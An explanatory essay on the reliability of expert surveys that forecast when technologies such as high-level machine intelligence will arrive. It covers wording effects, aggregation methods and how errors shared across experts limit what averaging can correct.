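# How Reliable Expert Surveys of Technology Timelines Are, and How Shared Blind Spots Bias Them

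## What a timeline survey is and how its accuracy can be judged

In a timeline survey, researchers ask experts when a technology will exist, or how likely it is to exist by certain years, and boil the answers down to a typical date. Such surveys go back to the 1960s at least and have covered weather forecasting, moon bases and artificial organs. The best-known recent ones ask AI researchers when machines will do every task better than people. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, report that in 2023 the typical answer was an even chance by 2047, and that a year earlier it had been 2060. (Their review comes from the research organisation RAND; language models drafted most of the text and the researchers checked it.)

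Anyone who has to plan around such a date would like to know how much weight to give it. People who work on a technology surely know something about it, but not necessarily when it will arrive, and surveying thousands of them doesn't show that they do.

### How a survey arrives at a date

*Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964), also from RAND, documents nearly every step of its procedure, so it is a good example of how a survey produces a forecast date.

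To get events to ask about, the experimenters asked a panel on scientific breakthroughs to name inventions that it thought both urgently needed and feasible within fifty years, then sorted the replies into 49 items. One item was simply "Reliable weather forecasts", a weak definition because it leaves out how many days ahead the forecasts must reach and how often they must be right. Two meteorologists with the same view of their field could give very different years because they had different forecasts in mind.

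They approached about 150 people for six subject panels. Eighty-two filled in at least one questionnaire, and just over half of those (42) were RAND staff or consultants. Agreement among the respondents may therefore partly reflect their shared connection to RAND.

For each item, each panellist gave the probability that it would arrive in each of several time intervals, which ran from 1965 to 2013 and beyond. From these answers the experimenters worked out the year by which each panellist gave the item a 50% chance of arriving. They then took the median, or middle value, of those years as the aggregate forecast, the single forecast that combines all the answers. For weather forecasts the median was 1975. A quarter of the panel had a year before 1972, and a quarter had one after 1988. Other surveys combine answers differently, for example with a mean. Many later surveys ask directly for a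 year or a probability, and the choice affects the answer.

Readers of a survey often remember only the middle year. The range from 1972 to 1988 also needs careful reading, because it shows how much the panellists' even-chance years differed, not how unsure each panellist was. If all of them had answered 1975, the range would have been zero, even though each might still have thought 2010 quite possible.

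Gordon and Helmer sent their panel four questionnaires, about two months apart. Between rounds, they showed the panel where it agreed, invited dissenters to give reasons and reworded unclear items. This makes their study a Delphi survey, in which experts answer over several rounds, see the group's earlier answers and may revise their own. Dayé (2018), in *How to train your oracle*, traces the method to experiments by logicians and mathematicians at RAND in the early 1950s. In a RAND study of November 1951, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to damage the USA beyond repair, as heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs* recounts. Dalkey (1967), in *Delphi*, gives the method's distinctive features as anonymity, controlled feedback and a statistical group answer. Together, these should prevent a committee's loudest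 member, or its wish to agree, from deciding the result.

A panel's median date can shift by decades between rounds. For drugs that control personality, the median was 2050 at the first estimate, 2000 after the next questionnaire and 1983 after the last. Pharmacology can't have changed much in those few months, but the item's wording and the panel's membership had, and Gordon and Helmer could not say what caused the shift.

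### What would make a date wrong

Suppose, for the sake of argument, that reliable weather forecasts had arrived in 1985. Was 1975 wrong? The middle panellist had given an even chance of arrival by 1975, and with it an even chance of arrival later or never. An arrival in 1985 fits that statement, and so would an arrival in 1970. A bare year with no probability attached is worse off still. One person may "predict" the year when a thing becomes more likely than not while another predicts the year when it becomes almost certain, as AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) points out. (AI Impacts is a research group that surveys AI researchers.)

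A large set of forecasts can be tested for calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. A group is well calibrated if about half of the inventions it gave a 50% chance of arriving by some year arrived on time, along with about nine in ten of those it gave a 90% chance.

Calibration on its own comes cheap. Somebody who knows only that half of all such inventions arrive on time can answer 50% to every question and have perfect calibration without knowing anything about any particular invention. The Brier score catches this. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Zero is a perfect score and 1 the worst possible. Here are three invented forecasts that a technology would exist by 2020:

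| Technology | Stated probability | Outcome | Gap | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cheaper battery | 0.9 | 1 (arrived) | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| A new vaccine | 0.6 | 0 (did not) | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| A flying taxi | 0.2 | 0 (did not) | 0.2 | 0.04 |

The squared gaps add up to 0.41, and dividing by three gives a score of about 0.14. This is better than the 0.25 the forecaster would have scored by answering 50% every time. But if the vaccine had come in time, its gap would have been 0.4, its square 0.16, and the average 0.07. Because one outcome can halve the score, three forecasts are far too few to judge a forecaster by.

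No survey forecast of when machines will outdo people at everything has been resolved. Sarma and colleagues point out that this is a one-time event that has not occurred, so nobody has a track record of predicting it. The accuracy of these surveys can therefore be judged only from indirect evidence.

Some evidence of a survey's accuracy comes from nearer-term questions that the same kind of people answered. In 2022 AI researchers expected that AI would not write simple Python programs until around 2027. In *Shrinking AGI timelines* (March 2025), published by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, Benjamin Todd judges that it could do so by 2024 at the latest. A miss like that should lower trust in longer-term forecasts somewhat, but it is hard to tell how much, because people who forecast the near term well or badly may not do the same for the distant future. The same doubt applies to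 superforecasters, generalists selected for their strong records in forecasting tournaments, because those tournaments mostly concern events a few months or years away. AI researchers know the subject but have no special skill at forecasting, while superforecasters have that skill but no special knowledge of AI. Sarma and colleagues find no empirical basis for deciding whether subject knowledge or forecasting skill should count for more.

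Old surveys about other technologies also offer a useful comparison, to the extent that those technologies resemble the new one. Researchers can check a survey's consistency without waiting for the outcome. If the same population gives dates decades apart for two questions with nearly the same meaning, at least one of the dates is a poor guide.

Agreement among the experts is much weaker evidence of accuracy, though more tempting to rely on. When Dalkey could look up the answers, in almanacs for example, the group's opinions converged over the rounds and the median moved towards the truth more often than not. When he couldn't, he could report only that opinions converged. He also describes an experiment in which 23 people answered twenty almanac questions, saw a summary of the group's answers, and answered again. A control group of 11 answered twice with no feedback and no reminder of their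 first answers. On all but two questions the control group converged about as much as the other group, and its second answers were just as accurate. Much of the convergence therefore came from people thinking again on their own. Some of it probably came from the feedback, since the range of answers narrowed more regularly in the group that had it, but Dalkey could not separate the effect of useful information from that of social pressure. Sackman (1974), in *Delphi Assessment*, went further and concluded that the conventional Delphi method was unreliable and lacked scientific validation.

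### Individual and shared error

A simple example shows why agreement proves so little. A hundred people read the same faulty thermometer, which shows 21 degrees when the room is at 18. Some look from slightly above and others from below, so they write down readings such as 20.7, 21.1 or 21.2. Their average is very close to 21.0. Another thousand readers would bring it even closer to 21.0 but would not correct the three-degree error.

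The small differences between readers are individual error, which is particular to each person and tends to cancel in an average. The three degrees are shared error, which everybody has in common and averaging can't remove. Individual error can be estimated quite well from the list of readings alone, but shared error can't be detected there, because the readings would agree just as closely if the thermometer were accurate. A second thermometer could reveal the shared error, but forecasts about a technology that doesn't exist yet can only be checked against the event itself.

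Experts have a shared blind spot when nearly all of them lack or neglect the same piece of information, which can lead them to the same error. Gordon and Helmer acknowledged one in advance, saying that a study like theirs could narrow down the dates of developments that can be extrapolated from the present, but could not hope to uncover unexpected breakthroughs. Their population panel may have had another. The middle half of its answers all lay below a simple continuation of past growth, and Bauman, in *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, puts the resulting error at about 80 years. More generally, Dalkey thought people who praised groups overlooked the truism that a group has at least as much misinformation available to it as any of its members. Many of today's AI forecasters also move in the same circles and have the same incentives, which Sarma and colleagues list as a source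 of correlated errors.

### What people want from the date

Shared error doesn't matter if a survey is meant only to report what experts believe. Asking a fair sample a clear question achieves that, even if every respondent turns out to be wrong about the technology. But if the survey is used to predict the event, the prediction includes all of the shared error.

People also use surveys to judge whether a date is plausible, and dismissing an early date requires a stronger assumption than taking it seriously. Todd compares the situation to an aeroplane that 30% of experts expect to explode. The other 70% may be right, but a passenger shouldn't board as though the question were settled. An early date is worth taking seriously if a fair number of informed people find it plausible and there is some reason to think that the survey did not mainly attract enthusiasts. Dismissing it because few experts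 expect it means assuming that they would see the technology coming, which would be false if they shared a blind spot.

The main views on AI surveys differ largely over this. AI Impacts regards the surveys as useful evidence. It argues that individual predictions must often be wrong by many decades, since they contradict one another, but that the aggregate may still be fairly informative. That hope is reasonable, but it depends on the error the respondents share being small, and the spread of their answers can't show whether it is.

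Todd is more sceptical. He looks at when five groups, from company leaders to superforecasters, expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI that can match people across most kinds of work. He finds different weaknesses in each group and considers none of them especially reliable. He says AGI before 2030 is within the range of expert opinion, but that expert opinion can't settle whether it will arrive by then.

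In his 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubts that expert consensus would give any warning that a technology is close. He argues that a technology often still looks decades away a few years before it appears, even to the people about to build it. This is because not knowing how to do something feels much the same whether it is two years away or fifty. Yudkowsky says that Wilbur Wright thought in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and Wright flew in 1903.

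One of the essay's readers replied with the example of a twenty-sided die. Someone rolling until a 1 comes up should always expect to need twenty more rolls, even just before the roll that succeeds. In the terms of a timeline survey, the date by which success has a 50% chance is always about fourteen rolls away. This forecaster is perfectly calibrated but never warns that a 1 is about to come up, so a lack of warning does not by itself show that experts forecast badly. No one has inside knowledge of a die roll, but Yudkowsky also argues that the timing of a breakthrough depends on what the best-informed people know, and that most researchers are not among them. If he is right, most survey respondents lack the same facts, and asking more of them would not supply those facts.

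## How the wording, the sample and the averaging method change the reported date

The 2047 date for machines outdoing people at every task comes from the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which AI Impacts and several academic collaborators ran in October 2023. The anonymised answers of the 2,778 AI researchers who took part are public, so anyone can redo the calculation with different choices. Some choices hardly change the date, while others move it by decades.

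### From three answers to one year

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the peer-reviewed account of their survey, defines as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They told respondents to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury. They also told them to consider whether machines could do the work, regardless of whether anyone would use them for it, and to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

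Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Half were asked for the number of years until HLMI has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible (the fixed-probabilities wording). The other half were asked how likely HLMI is within 10, 20 and 40 years (the fixed-years wording).

A respondent who gave the median answers to the fixed-probabilities questions would have said 5, 20 and 50 years. Those answers don't include a probability for 2047, which was 24 years away, so the researchers fitted a curve to estimate it. They used the gamma distribution, a family of smooth curves that start at zero and climb towards 100%. Two numbers determine the whole curve, so it can pass exactly through two points but usually not through three. For this respondent the mismatch is small, because a gamma curve through the first two points gives about 89% at 50 years, where the respondent said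 90%.

Other answers fit much worse. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), a reanalysis published by AI Impacts, shows a respondent who gave a 90% chance within 150 years, where the fitted curve gives 99.98%. The original method picks the curve with the smallest squared gaps between stated and fitted probabilities, so it treats this error as small, although the respondent left a 10% chance of a longer wait and the curve leaves only 0.02%.

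The last step was to average the probabilities from all 1,714 usable curves for each future year. The resulting aggregate forecast reaches 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047. The 2047 date is therefore not an average of the years that people named.

Averaging the years would not have worked, because some people answered "never", which the researchers entered as 100 million years. On a similar question about occupations, Adamczewski finds a mean of about 784,000 years to a 50% chance. Three "nevers" among 400 answers are enough to produce a mean that large. Averaging probabilities avoids the problem, since a "never" counts as 0% in every year.

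### Asking for a year or for a probability

The table gives the median answers Adamczewski reports, before any curve fitting. Full automation of labour, in the last column, is the point when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.

| Question | HLMI | Full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
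| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (full automation) | 50% | 10% |

Respondents asked for a year typically gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years. Those asked for a probability typically gave it a 30% chance within 20 years and a 50% chance within 40. The survey assigned the wording at random, and each group had more than 800 people, so the two groups should have held similar views. The difference therefore almost certainly comes from the wording.

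The gap between the two wordings remains after curve fitting. When Grace and colleagues combined the answers for each wording separately, the fixed-probabilities group gave an even chance of high-level machine intelligence within 17 years, and the fixed-years group within 34. Counted from 2023, those dates are 2040 and 2057. The published date of 2047 combines both groups' answers.

The fixed-years wording also gave later dates in the 2016 and 2022 surveys, and it does the same for more modest events, such as machines being able to replace retail salespeople. The median respondent given the fixed-years wording put the chance of that at 50% by 2043. Only about 15% of respondents given the fixed-probabilities wording chose a year after 2043 for a 50% chance.

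Grace and colleagues report this effect without explaining it. Perhaps people asked for the year when the chance reaches 90% assume that the thing will happen and think only about when, whereas people given a list of years can easily write 0% next to each. Many respondents may also have had no settled view before they read the question. Adamczewski mentions this possibility, which would make expert opinion about the date unstable or even undefined, but he considers it a rather philosophical point and thinks a combined figure is still useful.

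### Asking about tasks or about occupations

The gap between the forecast dates for HLMI and full automation of labour is larger. Grace and colleagues asked a separate group about full automation and received 774 usable answers. In the aggregate forecast, full automation had an even chance of arriving by 2116, 69 years after the equivalent date for HLMI.

In all three surveys, in 2016, 2022 and 2023, respondents put the full automation of occupations more than sixty years after high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Full automation should arrive no later than HLMI, because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, and machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every occupation too.

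Grace and colleagues say they don't know why the forecasts differ, but they point to two differences between the questionnaires. One is that only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People who expected a war or a collapse could therefore have given later dates for full automation without disagreeing with the HLMI forecasts. The aggregate forecast gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047, but full automation only about 20% by 2051. For the missing assumption to explain the whole gap, respondents would have had to be very pessimistic, putting the chance of such a disruption by mid-century at very roughly 60%.

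The order of the questions also differed. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a surgeon's working day may bring to mind obstacles that the phrase "every task" does not. This explanation seems more promising to me than the others, but the survey can't separate them.

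In an earlier preprint under the same title, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) suggest two more explanations, based on interviews they held while testing the questions. Respondents may have pictured physical work when they read about occupations but not when they read about tasks. Or they may have estimated when employers would actually replace people, despite being told to consider only feasibility. Neither account reports testing any of these explanations. A test would be fairly simple. The researchers could ask half the respondents about the four occupations before the HLMI question, or add the missing assumption to the question on full automation, and see whether the gap shrinks.

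Grace and colleagues also asked respondents how far their own area of AI had come towards human level since they started working in it. At a constant pace, the median area would get there in 19 years, which is much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for full automation. This favours the earlier date only weakly, because the same people supplied the figures and an area such as speech recognition can reach human level long before machines can do everything.

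Readers mostly see the earlier date. Adamczewski looked at twenty articles that cite the preprint and found seven that gave a date for either event. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave dates for both HLMI and full automation.

### Combining the answers differently

In his recalculation, Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones that pass through each respondent's three points, took the median probability in each year instead of the mean, and pooled the answers on HLMI and full automation with equal weight.

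Five invented experts show what the median does:

| | A | B | C | D | E | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance by 2040 | 2% | 5% | 10% | 60% | 95% | 34% | 10% |
| Chance by 2100 | 20% | 70% | 95% | 100% | 100% | 77% | 95% |

Two confident experts pull the mean well above the median in 2040, while one doubter pulls it well below the median by 2100. The median curve therefore starts lower and climbs faster, which makes the timing of the event look more certain. Adamczewski found this pattern for HLMI, full automation and all four occupations.

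His results, next to his rerun of the original method, are as follows. (The rerun gives 2110 for full automation, slightly earlier than the published 2116.)

| Calculation | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, gamma curves, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Full automation, gamma curves, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both pooled, flexible curves, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

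The pooled forecast reaches 80% in 2103, seven years before the original forecast for HLMI alone, even though half its weight comes from the event that respondents expected much later. The earlier date results from using the median, which is not affected by how doubtful the most doubtful respondents are.

Replacing the gamma curves with flexible ones barely changes the aggregate forecast, because most of the gamma curves were already acceptable. Adamczewski is still confident that the flexible curves are an improvement, since they no longer depart from respondents' answers. Using the median instead of the mean has a large effect, but he has very low confidence that the median is better. He chose it mainly for convenience, because the median of the years and the median of the probabilities give the same curve.

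One argument for a third method, the geometric mean of the odds, is that it gives more weight to extreme answers. Suppose one expert says 10% and another says 1%. The ordinary mean is 5.5%, and if the second expert changes to 0.1%, it falls only to about 5%, although that expert now thinks the event is ten times less likely. The geometric mean of the odds falls from 3.2% to 1.0%. This is an advantage if the expert has good grounds for saying 0.1%, but not if the expert is just overconfident. The method doesn't work for this survey because many people answered 0% or 100%, and a single 0% can make the whole result zero.

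Pooling the two events also has a large effect, and Adamczewski is moderately confident in this choice. He argues that people will remember one number regardless, and that publishing two lets readers pick the one they like. He also points out that the original method already pools the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers. But the 50% date of 2073 depends on weighting the two questions equally, and there is no particular reason to think equal weights are right. If most respondents misread the question about occupations, half the weight goes to answers based on a misreading.

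He is most confident in the change that shows how much the respondents disagreed, which does not alter the date. For the pooled event, the middle half of respondents gave probabilities from 1% to 60% by 2048, and from 25% to 100% by 2103. On full automation by 2080 or 2100, respondents split into two camps, one near zero and one near certainty, so the average of about 50% describes hardly anyone's view. The original charts instead show a narrow band around the average curve, which indicates how precisely the survey measured the average opinion. The band narrowed between 2022 and 2023 because more people took part, although their views remained as far apart as before.

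### Who answers

Grace and colleagues invited people who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. They found 20,066 email addresses, of which 18,459 worked, and 15% of the people at those working addresses answered at least one question. That response rate is ordinary for a survey of this size, but the views of the other 85% are unknown and could change the result a great deal. If the people who answered gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047 and the rest would have given it 40%, the average for both groups together would be 41.5%.

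AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) paid respondents $50 for a questionnaire that took about 16 minutes, in order to reach more than just enthusiasts. The researchers first offered the money to 1,003 people and nothing to another 1,003, then extended the offer to everyone after comparing the response rates. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, which gave people with strong opinions about AI risk less information for deciding whether to respond. However, it included some of the organisers' names and links to the earlier surveys, so recipients could find out more.

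They also used public information to compare 369 people who had responded with 589 who had not. Researchers in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among nonrespondents, and women were 66% as common. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average invitee. Most of these traits had no statistically significant link with the date people gave for HLMI. Geography was the exception. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest, and people in Asia were somewhat less likely to respond. Fuller participation there would probably have made the reported date a little earlier.

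These checks make a large bias less likely. But the comparison by citations split the respondents into four groups of about 50 to 60 people, so only a big difference would stand out. A check on public traits also can't detect a difference in opinion between people who answered and people who didn't if they have the same job, country and citation count.

Grace and colleagues also asked respondents how much they had already thought about when HLMI would arrive, and only 7.6% said "a great deal". This is good evidence that the survey did not mainly attract people with an agenda. It also means that most of the dates came from people who had not thought a great deal about the question and were probably more easily swayed by its wording.

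### When the question itself is the faulty thermometer

A perfect sample would not have solved the problem of wording. If everyone had received the fixed-probabilities wording, the survey would have reported an even chance of HLMI by about 2040, and the answers would not have revealed that another reasonable question leads to a date 17 years later. Wording can create shared error even among experts with no common blind spot.

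Wording can have much larger effects. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which college graduates estimated the risk AI poses to humanity's survival. The graduates' estimates differed by a factor of almost a million depending on how the researchers asked, and were far lower when the question included examples of other unlikely events. AI researchers are used to numbers and know the subject, so they may be somewhat less affected by wording. Grace and colleagues still count the wording effects in their own survey as evidence against the accuracy of its forecasts.

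Assigning the two wordings at random, as they did, shows how far apart the answers are but not which is closer to the truth. In the preprint, Grace and colleagues say they do not know which wording is more accurate, and they give both equal weight. Equal weighting works well if one wording produces dates that are too early and the other produces dates that are too late by a similar amount. If both err in the same direction, it is less accurate than using the better wording alone. The same applies to the questions about tasks and occupations, where the possible error is larger. If HLMI and full automation are the same event, any single year is more than 34 years away from at least one of 2047 and 2116.

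## How averaging removes individual errors but leaves shared ones

A change of wording shifted the even-chance date for high-level machine intelligence by 17 years, moving the answers of hundreds of people in the same direction. Averaging doesn't remove a shared error like this. Even if the error is only moderately large, a survey of thousands of experts may be no more accurate than the average of three or four people who err independently.

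### Splitting the error in two

Suppose that N experts forecast how many years a technology will take to arrive. Expert i's answer is

xᵢ = truth + b + eᵢ

where b is the shared error and eᵢ is that expert's individual error. Say the technology will really take 30 years, the shared error is −10 years, and five experts have individual errors of +3, −4, +1, +5 and −5 years. They answer 23, 16, 21, 25 and 15, and the mean is 20. The individual errors in this tidy example add up to exactly zero, so the mean is wrong by the whole of the shared error and nothing else.

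Nobody knows these errors in advance, so the model treats them as random. It assumes that both kinds average out to zero over many surveys, and that the individual errors are unrelated to one another and to b. The shared error has variance τ² and each individual error has variance σ². (Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so τ and σ are the typical sizes of the two errors.)

Averaging leaves b as it was, because every answer contains it. The individual errors shrink. The sum of N unrelated errors has variance Nσ², and dividing the sum by N divides its variance by N², which leaves σ²/N. The mean therefore has

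error variance = τ² + σ²/N

If the standard deviation is 10 years for individual errors (σ) and 5 years for the shared error (τ), a single expert is typically wrong by about 11 years, the mean of ten experts by 5.9 years, and the mean of a hundred by 5.1 years. Adding more experts cannot reduce the typical error below the 5 years that comes from the shared error.

### How many independent experts a survey is worth

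The errors of two experts have only b in common, so their covariance is τ², while each error has a variance of τ² + σ². Dividing one by the other gives the error correlation:

ρ = τ²/(τ² + σ²)

The correlation between experts' errors is 0 if they share no error and 1 if they share all of it. Errors can be highly correlated even if no expert copies another. In Hong, Page and Riolo's model (*Incentives, Information, and Emergent Collective Accuracy*, 2012), forecasters who look at identical features of a situation make perfectly correlated predictions.

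The effective number of experts is the number n of fully independent experts whose average would be as accurate as the average of the actual group. If each of them were individually as accurate as the people in the survey, their mean would have an error variance of (τ² + σ²)/n. Setting this equal to the survey's error variance gives

(τ² + σ²)/n = τ² + σ²/N

and dividing both sides by τ² + σ² gives 1/n = ρ + (1 − ρ)/N, or

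n = N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ)

The formula counts every expert in full (n = N) when ρ = 0 and the whole group as one expert (n = 1) when ρ = 1. For values of ρ in between, n approaches 1/ρ as the group grows. With an error correlation of 0.3, the 2,778 respondents to the 2023 AI survey would count as 2,778/(1 + 2,777 × 0.3), or about 3.3, independent experts. Their real error correlation is unknown, so the table shows several values.

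| Error correlation | 10 experts | 100 experts | 2,778 experts | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 2,778 | none |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 97 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10.0 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

Even a correlation of 0.01, which would be hard to notice in practice, makes the 2,778 respondents worth fewer than a hundred.

In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed more generally that a set of dependent sources is as informative as a smaller number of independent ones, and worked out limits on how precise their combined information can be. They focused on jointly normal errors, which they considered a reasonable approximation in many practical cases. The formula above uses only variances, so it doesn't require normal errors, but it assumes that all experts are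 equally accurate and that every pair's errors are equally correlated.

Clemen and Winkler also found that the value of each additional source can fall very rapidly. If the correlation between experts' errors is 0.3, a second expert raises the effective number of independent experts from 1 to 1.54, while a tenth raises it only from 2.65 to 2.70.

The benefit of adding an expert depends heavily on who that expert is, though. Suppose a survey already has a thousand respondents with an error correlation of 0.3. Another thousand of the same kind would raise the effective number of independent respondents by less than 0.01. One equally accurate person whose errors were unrelated to theirs would raise it by a full 1, provided that person's answer received about 23% of the weight. In a simple average, it would receive only 1/1,001 of the weight and make almost no difference.

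### What shared error does to the range of dates

In a hypothetical 2024 survey, 1,580 experts predict when a technology will arrive, and their typical answer is 18 years later, in 2042.

Forecast errors are better measured using the logarithm of the number of years than the number itself. If a technology is 18 years away, a forecast can't be 30 years too early, but it can easily be 30 years too late. On a logarithmic scale, errors become factors, so "half as long" and "twice as long" are equally big mistakes. If σ, the typical size of an individual error, is 1 and τ, the typical size of the shared error, is 0.5 in natural logarithms, then an individual error typically multiplies or divides the forecast by about 2.7, and the shared error by about 1.65.

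If we ignore the shared error, the typical error of the mean is 1/√1,580, or 0.025. A 95% interval extends 1.96 times that far on either side, or 0.049, which corresponds to a factor of 1.05. Dividing and multiplying 18 years by 1.05 gives roughly 17 to 19 years, so the technology would almost certainly arrive between 2041 and 2043.

With the shared error included, the typical error of the mean is √(0.25 + 0.0006), or about 0.50. The interval now extends 0.98 on either side, a factor of 2.67, so it runs from roughly 7 to 48 years, or from about 2031 to 2072. The central date is still 2042, but the interval is now 41 years wide instead of 2.

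| Shared error τ | Error correlation | Effective number of experts | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1,580 | 2041 to 2043 |
| 0.25 | 0.06 | 17 | 2035 to 2053 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 5 | 2031 to 2072 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 2027 to 2152 |

Almost all of the uncertainty now comes from τ. With τ at 0.5, adding unlimited experts would make the interval end about three weeks earlier. A survey of just 20 experts would have given an interval of 2030 to 2077, which is not much worse than the result from 1,580.

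The narrow band in the charts of the 2023 AI survey is like the interval from 2041 to 2043. A reader who reads the band as the uncertainty about the arrival date is assuming that τ is zero.

τ is hard to estimate for a real survey. Forecasts whose dates have already passed are the obvious evidence, but the AI survey itself gives some reason to doubt that τ is tiny. Its two wordings led to even-chance dates 17 and 34 years away. These differ by a factor of two, so whatever the truth is, at least one wording is off by a factor of 1.4 or more, or 0.35 in logarithms. Combining the wordings may cancel some of this error. But the 0.35 comes from wording alone, before counting any errors about the technology, so an overall τ of 0.5 looks fairly modest to me.

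### Why agreement is weak evidence

The algebra shows why the answers can't reveal the shared error, as in the thermometer example. Subtracting the group's mean from an expert's answer gives

xᵢ − mean = eᵢ − average individual error

and b has dropped out. The spread of the answers therefore says a lot about σ and nothing about τ. The five experts who answered 23, 16, 21, 25 and 15 would have been exactly as far apart if their shared error had been zero, or +40 years.

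Experts can therefore agree closely for very different reasons. Suppose five doctors give a patient the same diagnosis. If each ordered a separate scan, their agreement is good evidence, because five scans are unlikely to be faulty in the same way. If they all looked at one scan, their agreement mostly shows that the scan is easy to read. *Combining Overlapping Information* (Clemen, 1987) studies how a decision-maker should combine opinions when experts share information. People who forecast the same technology have usually read many of the same papers and seen the same charts, so I expect their agreement to be more like that of the doctors who shared one scan.

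Disagreement is more informative, since forecasts that contradict one another can't all be right. Page's *Leveraging Diversity* makes this exact with the diversity prediction theorem, under which the squared error of the average answer equals the average squared error of the individuals minus the diversity of their answers. Diversity here is the average squared distance from the group's mean. Suppose three experts say 10, 20 and 30 years and the technology takes 30. The individual squared errors are 400, 100 and 0, which average 166.7. Subtracting the diversity of 66.7 leaves a squared error of 100 for the group, whose mean of 20 is ten years off. If the technology takes 20 years instead, the diversity is still 66.7, but the average individual squared error falls to 66.7 and the group's error to zero, so diversity alone doesn't show how accurate the average is.

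Page's real-world example is the crowd that guessed the weight of a steer for the Victorian scientist Francis Galton. The average squared error of the guesses was 2,956.0 and their diversity was 2,955.4, so the crowd's squared error was only 0.6. These errors could be calculated only because the steer had been weighed.

The theorem is true of any set of numbers, which limits what it can prove. *The Robustness of the Diversity Prediction Theorem I* (2023) explains that, as a mathematical fact, the average answer can be expected to do better than an answer picked at random, so averaging is sensible. But adding diversity does not necessarily make the average better. If the three experts had said 0, 20 and 40 years about a technology that took 20, the diversity would have quadrupled to 266.7, but so would the average individual error, and the group would have been no more accurate. *Fatal errors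 and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) criticises arguments for diversity that rely on the theorem but neglect the role of ability.

Agreement can look even more impressive when experts answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a technology will exist by 2050. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet proved that if voters are independent and each is more likely than not to be right, a majority becomes more reliable as the group grows, approaching certainty. If each expert is right 70% of the time, a majority of three is right 78% of the time and a majority of 101 more than 99.99% of the time. Now suppose the experts all rely on the same evidence, which is sound in three cases out of four and misleading in the fourth. Each expert is right 90% of the time when the evidence is sound and 10% when it is misleading, which is still 70% overall. But a majority of three is now right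 only about 74% of the time, and a majority of a million only 75%, because nearly all the experts are wrong when the evidence is misleading.

Condorcet's theorem fails here because the voters aren't independent, even if they have never met. A secret ballot stops people from influencing one another's votes, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out that shared evidence, concepts and methods still make those votes correlated. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that many expert panels have this problem. Anonymity in a Delphi survey has the same limit, because it can't give the panel better evidence.

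### What measures of disagreement can show

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) shows how much one can learn by analysing disagreement carefully. The survey asked economists and other groups about the American economy in 2030 and 2050. Respondents gave the probability of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, where "rapid" meant that AI would surpass people at most mental and physical tasks. They also gave 10th, 50th and 90th percentile forecasts for outcomes such as economic growth, both overall and assuming rapid progress.

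The researchers fitted a probability distribution to each economist's answers and combined the distributions into a mixture. In effect, they picked a scenario, then an economist, then an outcome from that economist's distribution. They calculated how much each of four sources of variation contributes to the mixture's variance, treating slow and moderate progress as a single scenario.

| Source of variance | Economic growth, 2030 | Share of people in the labour force, 2050 |
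|---|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about the outcome in a given scenario | 78.7% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement about the outcome in a given scenario | 16.1% | 39.7% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about how likely the scenarios are | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Karger and colleagues conclude that economists disagree mainly about what capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about how fast AI will progress. Some of that disagreement may arise because people imagine quite different machines when they read "rapid". The researchers think this had a limited effect, because the written explanations mostly departed from the scenarios in similar ways.

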